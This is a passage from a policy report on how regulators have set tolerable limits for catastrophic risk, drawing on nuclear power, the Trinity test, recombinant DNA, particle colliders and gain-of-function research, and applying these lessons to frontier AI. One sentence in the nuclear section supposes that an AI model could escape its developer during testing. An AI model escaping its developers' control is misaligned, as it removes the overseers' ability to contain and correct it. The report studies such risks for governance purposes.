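| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The clearest result was that the experts rejected companies as sole judges. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54). Nuclear regulation offers a model for the panels they preferred. In 1992 HSE was overseen by a commission whose members represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public, but the law barred the commission from telling HSE what to do about a particular licence. Interested groups could therefore help choose the principles without deciding who met them.

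The experts were less keen on involving the public than HSE was. They wanted input from academics (1.43) and AI companies (1.12) more than from the people most affected (1.04) or the public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacked technical knowledge. Extinction would affect everyone, so in that case the people most affected are the public. Technical knowledge matters for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but much less for deciding whether that probability is acceptable. The sample was also far from global, since 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France.

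### Routes to a decision

National legislation is the route HSE had in mind. It has the great advantage that courts can enforce it, but each legislature answers only to its own voters. European countries have partly dealt with this problem for industrial projects through the Espoo Convention of 1991, which requires a government to notify and consult neighbours whose environment a project might seriously harm, but doesn't give them a veto. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would have to notify and consult every other country.

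In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear from experts and debate before they vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's abortion law in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. A Global Assembly of 100 people discussed climate change in 2021. A 100-person global assembly on AI, with seats in proportion to population, would have about 18 members from India and four from the United States, although the United States now has much more influence over AI than India does.

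An assembly could avoid the dispute over probability by answering conditional questions, such as what benefits would justify a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction. Unlike people answering a poll, its members would have time to think about such small probabilities. But 100 people can't consent for 8 billion, and governments would be free to ignore the assembly's conclusions.

An international agreement could bind the countries where developers work. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed one in November 2026 and hopes to conclude it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that this "Manchester Compact" would have. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check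 that developers are managing the risks. The public must be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks would give people much of the technical advice that HSE thought they were owed. But the proposal sets no limit on risk and names nobody who may decide that a remaining risk is worth taking. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting.

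Burnham says that elected governments must shape AI's future. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, but Chinese voters can't remove their government. The G20 includes the European Union and the African Union but not Pakistan or Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

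Countries outside the talks would have more reason to accept the result if it gave them a share of the gains. In the invented example, raising the other 6 billion people's chance of getting the medicine from 10% to just over 22% would turn a bad gamble into a good one for everybody. Burnham's guardrails mention science and medicine but do not guarantee anyone access to what AI produces.

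## How regulators weighed nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of regulators weighing a large benefit against the risk of a rare disaster. Reactors have run long enough that researchers can compare engineers' predictions with real accidents.

### Sizewell and Hinkley Point

In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that supplied most of England's power, applied to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry, heard 340 days of evidence between 1983 and 1985. He weighed the station's economic benefits against the danger to health and the damage to a protected stretch of coast. Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, quotes his conclusion that the "expected national economic benefits are sufficient to justify the risks".

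Both sides of that balance shifted after the inquiry closed. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and the prices of coal and oil roughly halved. Lord Ezra, a former head of the National Coal Board, told the House of Lords that the economic case now looked suspect. Peter Walker, the energy secretary, approved Sizewell B anyway in March 1987. He said in his statement (Hansard, 1987) that he had tested the case against much lower coal prices and still found the station the cheapest way to meet the need for new capacity. He also relied on the chief nuclear inspector's advice that the Soviet design and safety culture were too different for Chernobyl to affect Layfield's findings.

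Barnes's inquiry into a similar station at Hinkley Point followed in 1988 and 1989. His report, as catalogued in Mills Archive's *Hinkley Point Public Enquiries; Nine Volumes* (1990), covers the need for the station, its economics and the alternatives, then health and accidents. His benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year allowed for exceptions, since HSE expected that a handful of neighbours might face a slightly higher risk. Barnes also proposed that workers should face an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE treated that only as a check for managers, because the average depends on which workers the company includes.

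Hinkley Point C passed its safety inquiry, and John Wakeham, then energy secretary, gave consent for it in September 1990. But he left the financial approval to a review planned for 1994, according to Hansard (1990). The government had already halted the programme of new reactors after privatisation exposed how much they would cost. The review ended without public money for new stations, and the industry dropped the project because of its cost. A plant of a different design is now under construction at the site.

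Quantified cost-benefit analysis played a small part in the design of these stations. HSE admitted in 1992 that its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for it, because they could not estimate the probability and consequences of rare accidents accurately enough. They also seldom ordered a specific piece of equipment with a known price. Instead, an inspector would raise a problem and the designer would rework the plant to solve it, and afterwards neither could separate the cost of safety from other costs.

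### The American safety goals

Congress gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a single job, which the NRC described as making sure that, if the country uses nuclear energy, the public and the environment are adequately protected. The NRC was not responsible for promoting nuclear power. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

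In a 1980 draft that Felton (1982) later released under the Freedom of Information Act, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each kind of risk. For risks between the two, officials would consider the region's need for power and the dangers of the alternatives. HSE published a similar scheme eight years later.

The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 separate deaths. Some researchers had suggested powers of 2 or 3, but the committee objected that these would also rule out dams and large chemical stores near towns.

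The NRC adopted a simpler policy in 1986, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC took "significant" to mean roughly one-tenth of one per cent of the risks people already faced, and applied that figure in two ways:

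| | Existing risk of death per year | Goal for nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Early death in a reactor accident, for people within 1 mile | About 1 in 2,000, from all accidents | 1 in 2 million |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people within 10 miles | About 1 in 500, from all cancers | 1 in 500,000 |

Both goals are much stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, though they apply to the average neighbour and HSE's applies to the most exposed person. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer goal, which looks like a limit on harm to society, does not depend on how many people live nearby. A plant could meet it while causing an average of 0.002 cancer deaths a year if 1,000 people lived within ten miles, or two a year if a million did.

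The comparison with coal came from the 1980 draft. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor produces in a year. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant, and a goal of fewer than two. A reactor at the upper limit would have been about as deadly as the least harmful coal plant. A standard based on competing energy sources becomes stricter when wind or solar power replaces coal.

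The NRC has never used the goals to decide whether to license a plant. In 1990 it ruled that risk estimates were too uncertain for that, and told its staff to use the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were good enough. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) reported that the goals mainly influenced the guidelines for "backfits", new requirements for existing plants. Unless a backfit is needed for adequate protection, staff must find that it would substantially increase safety before they consider whether it is worth the cost. A cheap measure with a small benefit can fail this first test, whereas ALARP would require it. In 1983 the NRC had removed the words "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the equivalent of ALARP in radiation protection, from its goal for society.

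Because deaths are hard to calculate, NRC staff mostly work with substitutes, such as the target of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage. The 1986 policy also called for keeping the chance of a "large release" of radioactivity below 1 in a million a year, and the staff tried to define that term. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this target far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the NRC let them stop trying. The NRC has never set a goal for contaminated land. Its staff raised the subject again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the commissioners only updated the agency's guidance on costs and benefits.

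### Predictions and the accident record

The first full American risk study, published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. The world's power reactors have since accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years in total. The rate of severe accidents depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
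|---|---|---|
| Accidents that melted or destroyed a core (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that lost their cores (three of them at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents with a large release (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

Including small and experimental reactors from the early decades would add several more core melts.

If the 1975 estimate were right for every reactor, about one core-melt accident would be expected by now, and the chance of three or more would be 8%. At the NRC's target of 1 in 10,000, two would be expected, and the chance of three or more would be 32%. The record suggests that the 1975 estimate was too optimistic for the world's reactors but is consistent with the NRC's target. Counting the Fukushima reactors separately makes the target look worse, since the chance of five or more core melts would be only 5%. But that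 figure assumes the three reactors failed independently, when the same tsunami disabled them all.

The gap is much wider for large releases. If their probability were 1 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two or more large releases by now would be about 1 in 5,000. In 2012, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. They rounded this to one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years and noted that this rate was 200 times the NRC's 1990 estimate for a meltdown that escapes containment.

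Defenders of the predictions object that such counts mix very different plants. Chernobyl lacked the strong containment building of a Western reactor, and Fukushima's sea wall was too low for the tsunamis that could hit its coast. Operators have also fixed many of the faults these accidents exposed. Counting just after a disaster, as Lelieveld and colleagues did, also tends to exaggerate the accident rate. Critics reply that each accident happened in a way its operators had thought too unlikely to guard against properly, and that the next one may too.

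The operating record is too short to show whether large releases from modern plants are rarer than 1 in a million per year of reactor operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 million reactor-years without a large release, or almost 7,000 years with today's 440 or so reactors.

### The cost of refusing nuclear power

HSE advised people who reject one risk to consider the other risks they are choosing instead. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how large those other risks can be. After Fukushima, the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors at once and scheduled the rest for closure. The last three shut in April 2023.

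The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what replaced the lost electricity. They trained a statistical model on hourly records to predict each power station's output, then compared its predictions with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. In 2019, they calculated that the extra pollution from the phase-out was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year. In the version they published in 2022, they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

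The estimate depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. German coal generation fell during the 2010s as wind and solar power grew, so the 1,100 deaths are ones Germany might have avoided by cutting coal even faster. The model also assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors, although the same political movement campaigned for renewable energy and against nuclear power. Many victims of air pollution are old or ill, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make the harm from pollution smaller relative to the harm from accidents that kill younger people.

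Even so, a simple comparison suggests that the closures caused more deaths than they prevented. Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large release per year, the world's historical rate, closing them prevented an average of one such accident every 1,000 years. That accident would have to kill 1.1 million people to match 1,100 deaths a year from coal. Even if coal had killed only 110 people a year, the accident would have to kill 110,000. United Nations agencies expected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed at Chernobyl, and most higher estimates for Europe as a whole are in the tens of thousands.

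Adding the economic damage doesn't change the result. In 2016 the Japanese government expected Fukushima to cost about $190 billion. One accident on that scale every 1,000 years averages $190 million a year, far below the estimated cost of the phase-out. People may have had other reasons to close the reactors, such as radioactive waste or not wanting to live with even a small chance of losing a region.

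### Loosening the rules

Comparisons like this have strengthened the case for relaxing nuclear rules. The United States has moved faster than Britain, which is still waiting for its promised review of the tolerability framework. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. This partly reversed its 1974 decision to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the theory behind it. In January 2026 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told his department to drop ALARA from its own rules.

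That theory holds that any dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer, in proportion to the dose. In 1992 HSE used a figure of 5 deaths for every 100,000 people who each receive one millisievert, about half of what people in Britain get from natural sources in a year. At that rate, a measure that spares 1,000 workers one millisievert each would prevent 0.05 deaths, but it would prevent none if such small doses are harmless. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, preventing 0.05 deaths is worth about £113,000, and a disproportion factor of 10 could require the operator to spend ten times as much.

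HSE accepted that there was little or no direct evidence of harm at low doses, but thought there were good grounds for assuming it. The evidence has since grown stronger. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported that cancer deaths among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States rose with dose, even at low levels.

Supporters of reform argue that spending money to reduce tiny doses makes reactors more expensive and slower to build, so people burn more fossil fuel. Opponents fear that without ALARA, exposures could rise towards the legal limits. American law allows a worker 50 millisieverts a year. By HSE's estimate, each year at that dose carries a 1 in 400 chance of eventually dying from cancer, well above HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Actual doses are usually far lower, partly because operators have a duty to reduce them below the limit.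 A government that drops this duty should therefore reconsider the limit.

The case for relaxing the rules is strongest for small routine doses, where the possible harm is limited and regulators can measure exposure. It is weaker for severe accidents, which have happened more often than some had confidently predicted.

### What carries over to AI

Physics limits how bad a reactor accident can be. HSE explained that a power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, because the heat would scatter the fuel and stop the reaction. Countries could therefore survive three severe accidents and learn from each. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for AI, and if AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to correct the risk estimate.

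The American goals also share a weakness with HSE's individual limit. The one-tenth of one per cent rule would allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone at once. That is 200 times stricter than HSE's limit for a member of the public, but it would still mean an average of 4,000 deaths a year.

The NRC's trouble with substitute measures matters for AI because capability thresholds stand in for the risk from a model much as core damage stands in for deaths. NRC staff found the mismatch in their large-release target because they could calculate how releases of different sizes would affect people nearby. AI developers have no reliable way to check whether a capability threshold is far too strict or far too loose.

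Germany's example applies more directly to AI. A government that refuses a new AI model should ask what people will use instead, which might be an older model, a foreign one or no AI at all. But it is much harder to count the cures that a delayed AI might have found than to measure the pollution from Germany's coal plants.

Regulators also had more time to assess reactors. Twelve years passed between the opening of the Sizewell inquiry and the station's first electricity in 1995, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. The Generating Board needed Walker's consent and a licence from the nuclear inspectorate before it could start construction, and then needed the inspectorate's approval at each major stage. Frontier AI developers have generally trained their models without such a licence. A regulator could copy the nuclear system by requiring approval before a large training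 run, before the company uses the model internally and before release. Requiring approval only before release would be too late for some dangers, because a model could escape or be stolen while the company was still testing it.

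## How governments handled research that might cause a worldwide catastrophe

A few scientific projects have raised fears of worldwide harm, which makes them a closer comparison for frontier AI than nuclear power is. Physicists wondered whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and later whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Biologists worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes would spread a new disease. Governments are still deciding whether to pay for research that makes viruses and bacteria more dangerous and could start a pandemic.

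### Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released more energy than the hot air lost, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior manager of the American project to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did.

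Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, never believed in the danger. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online long after his death, Bethe (2020) wrote that nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the air around a bomb than inside a star, and that even in the Sun carbon would take millions of years to burn up.

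Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated a "safety factor", the energy the air would lose divided by the energy it would gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, but fell to about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond what the planned bombs could produce. In their report, dated a year after the test and kept secret until 1973, they still called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954, bomb designers made an error larger than a factor of 1.6 when they overlooked a reaction in lithium, and an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected energy.

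The story that Compton set a numerical limit comes from a magazine interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) that Teller's group gave no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

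About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone comes to an average of 7,000 deaths. That chance is well below HSE's yearly limit on the risk of death for one member of the public, but about 700,000 times higher than the limit for 2.3 billion deaths on the line through HSE's 50-death criterion.

Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945. The project's scientists and officials decided in secret to go ahead, and no outside body checked their reasoning. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists knew by then that ignition was impossible, although Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it.

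### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They hoped to find out how genes work and to make medicines such as insulin cheaply. But they mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

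The scientists at Asilomar could not calculate the probability of an epidemic, so they ranked kinds of experiment by how dangerous they might be and matched each to a level of containment. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The scientists agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to keep their NIH funding, but private companies did not have to follow them.

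Critics objected that people who wanted to do the research had written the rules, and that the meeting had left out deliberate misuse. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted some of the work in 1976 and asked a panel of residents with no expertise in the field to examine it. After months of hearings, the panel let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

Researchers soon found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in people and would be very hard to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists tested whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect mice, and found much less danger than many had feared. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982, and no known epidemic has come from this research.

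This is close to R2P2's precautionary approach. It worked partly because researchers could test the danger on a small scale, in mice, without endangering everyone. NIH both promoted and policed the research throughout, the same conflict of interest that Congress had ended for nuclear power in 1974.

NIH is now replacing the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them to all biological hazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research".

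### Particle colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to open a collider that would smash gold nuclei together to recreate the hot matter of the early universe. The benefit was scientific knowledge. Newspapers reported fears that the collisions might create "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. If strangelets existed, were stable enough and had a negative charge, they might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until they consumed the Earth.

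Brookhaven's director asked a group of physicists, including Wit Busza, to review the danger. Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did a separate study. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think that such strangelets could not form. They also cited evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not have survived and astronomers would see stars being destroyed.

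The comparison with the collider is imperfect. For example, a strangelet from a cosmic ray might move much faster than one from a collider and break up before it could do any harm. The groups therefore calculated several upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life, using more or less cautious assumptions. Kent multiplied such bounds by the 6 billion people then alive:

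| Evidence | Highest probability it allowed | Average deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, Dar's main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, middle assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar's group had called its main bound safe and stringent. Kent replied that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a gamble with the same average loss is at least as bad for anyone averse to risk. (The version that appeared in a journal in 2004 gave 120,000 deaths for the last row, because of a copying error that Kent corrected in 2015.)

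Dar's group also wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so a risk at the bound would make the destruction of the Earth more likely than not. Busza's group at first described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how this had happened. On the group's cautious assumptions, a collider certain to destroy the Earth would imply that cosmic rays had made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which therefore could not have survived. But if the collider's chance of destroying the Earth is only *p*, the expected number of strangelets is 10,000*p*, and

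chance that the Moon survives = e^(−10,000*p*)

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 37%. The Moon's survival shows that a catastrophe was not certain, but it would be unsurprising even if the risk were 1 in 10,000. Busza's group later lowered the bound tenfold, to the 1 in 100,000 in the table. A bound with 95% confidence would be three times higher, giving an expected death toll of 180,000.

After Kent's criticism, Busza's group withdrew its reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. It relied instead on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not dispute. Kent stressed that the figures were upper bounds and that the real risk might well be zero. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". But the societal-risk line and every ALARP calculation are based on the same multiplication.

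Kent derived his own limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. Scaling this limit to 6 billion people gives about 1 in a million billion a year, which is more than a thousand times stricter than the line through HSE's 50-death criterion. Counting future generations over the next billion years made the limit another 10 million times stricter.

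Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Critics said Kent's own limit ignored the benefits of physics and would stop many other activities. He accepted that benefits might justify the risk, but noted that the laboratories had called the risk negligible and had never argued that the benefits outweighed it.

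No outside regulator ruled on the question. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the collider partly because of the original review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. He had argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that ordinary scientific habits are too relaxed for such decisions, and he wanted somebody to play devil's advocate. A physicist can sensibly ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the error could destroy the Earth.

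The collider opened in 2000. CERN commissioned two more reviews for its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider. A group made up mostly of CERN's own physicists wrote the second, in 2008. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many comparable collisions on Earth as about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes would. Opponents sued in Hawaii, where a federal judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction. The Large Hadron Collider has caused no catastrophe, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

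### Making pathogens more dangerous

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 two groups made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. Such work might help scientists recognise a dangerous natural virus early and prepare vaccines, but it might also cause a pandemic if the virus escaped or somebody copied the method. Flu researchers voluntarily paused some of the work in 2012. After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, none involving this kind of research, the American government stopped new funding for studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

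Estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 3 million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of such work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu studies, calculated that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

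NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to examine the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Its lead investigator, Casagrande (2016), explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that most laboratory accidents come from human error, but that hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. His team had to borrow figures from other industries, so it could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk.

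The team could compare a modified virus with the natural one. Suppose accidents happen *a* times a year, each has a chance *q* of starting a pandemic, and the pandemic would kill *N* people. The average number of deaths per year is *a* × *q* × *N*. If the modified virus has a chance *q*′ and would kill *N*′ people, then

increase in risk = (*a* × *q*′ × *N*′) ÷ (*a* × *q* × *N*) = (*q*′ × *N*′) ÷ (*q* × *N*)

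The unknown accident rate cancels out when comparing the risk before and after a change. If a change doubled the chance that an accident would start a pandemic and tripled the deaths from that pandemic, the risk would rise sixfold whether accidents were common or rare.

But Casagrande said that nobody could interpret such a ratio without knowing how much risk was tolerable. He asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low level was enough to refuse funding, and whether it made sense to stop work on a modified strain while a laboratory down the hall studied a more dangerous natural one. He thought much of the dispute came from different views of the "baseline acceptable risk", and called for a "highest tolerable risk" for each level of laboratory containment. His team also judged which studies brought critical benefits that other research could not, but such judgements can't be compared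 with a number of expected deaths.

The government's biosecurity advisers did not supply the missing number. A draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that some studies should not be done because their potential benefits did not justify their risks. It left officials to judge the rest case by case, weighing scientific merit, ethics and public health. The government adopted a version of these recommendations in 2017 and lifted the pause that December. In 2024 it issued a broader policy, and *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) described how NIH planned to apply it.

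On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to halt funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. An NIH notice, quoted by the University of Maine, ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended the others. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

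The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more contagious, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body must review borderline projects and confirm that they fall outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition.

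The ban resembles HSE's refusal to accept some risks whatever the benefit, except that under a footnote officials must weigh the possible benefit of new medicines and vaccines against the harm. The rules set no numerical limit, so officials are to look for a "non-trivial likelihood" and disregard outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. The rules might therefore not cover an experiment with a one in a million chance of producing a virus that killed 10 million people, even though it would cause ten deaths on average.

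The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and such a ban would require new legislation. It also exempts most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new organisms, though officials will monitor how AI affects biology.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other scientists said it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The deadlines for setting up the review body and issuing guidance to universities fell in October and November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps paused projects on hold until NIH has set its requirements.

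### Whether anyone set a limit and enforced it

| | Atomic test | Recombinant DNA | Colliders | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sought | A bomb before Germany had one | Knowledge and medicines | Knowledge | Warning of pandemics, vaccines |
| Estimated probability | None in the technical report; Compton reportedly said just under 3 in a million | None | Upper bounds from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000 over ten years | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 33 billion a year for one laboratory |
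| Limit set beforehand | Only in Buck's account | No | No | No |
| Who decided | Project scientists and officials, in secret | Scientists, then NIH | The laboratories and the governments funding them | Federal funders and the White House |
| Outcome | No ignition | No known epidemic; rules relaxed | No catastrophe | Funding ban; review system still new |

No regulator in these cases set a tolerable probability of worldwide catastrophe, weighed it against measured benefits and enforced the result. Compton's figure comes closest to a limit, but nobody could have checked whether the test met it. American officials can enforce the pathogen policy by withdrawing funding, but the policy sets no numerical limit. Kent asked for agreed limits before the next risky experiment, and Casagrande asked for much the same thing more than a decade later.

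One reply is that informal review by experts worked well enough without a numerical limit on risk. Physicists used well-tested theories to dismiss the fears about atmospheric ignition and strangelets, and they were probably right that the true risk was zero or close to it. Arguing over whether to tolerate a risk of one in a billion or one in a trillion would have added nothing. A fixed limit might even have done harm at Asilomar, because nobody could have shown that recombinant DNA research met it, and patients would have waited longer for insulin.

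The good outcomes only weakly support this reply. Suppose that expert reviewers are equally likely to be reliable, approving only safe projects, or careless, approving projects that each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive two projects approved by careless reviewers 81% of the time, so survival raises the chance that the reviewers were reliable only from 50% to 55%. Some philosophers would say that survival is no evidence at all, because people can only look back on gambles that humanity survived. Others think it still counts as evidence, since survival was more likely if the reviewers were reliable.

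The collider physicists partly avoided this problem by looking at the Moon and the stars, because people might have survived to see those destroyed. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided it another way. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a catastrophe had time to happen. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Nobody can use this method for AI, because nobody has observed AI developing on other planets.

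Research may already have caused worldwide disasters that most people survived. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost unchanged and spread around the world, killing about 700,000 people by one estimate. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with research or with infected animals.

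## What AI companies and governments use as limits today

No government has set a tolerable probability of catastrophe for frontier AI. The limits in use come mostly from safety policies that AI companies themselves began publishing in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with such policies and describes the policies as ways to keep the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level". Hardly any of the companies give a number for that level.

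### Capability thresholds

Most companies rely on capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model has, or might have, a particular dangerous ability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, is the ability to give people with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises precautions against theft and filters that block dangerous requests.

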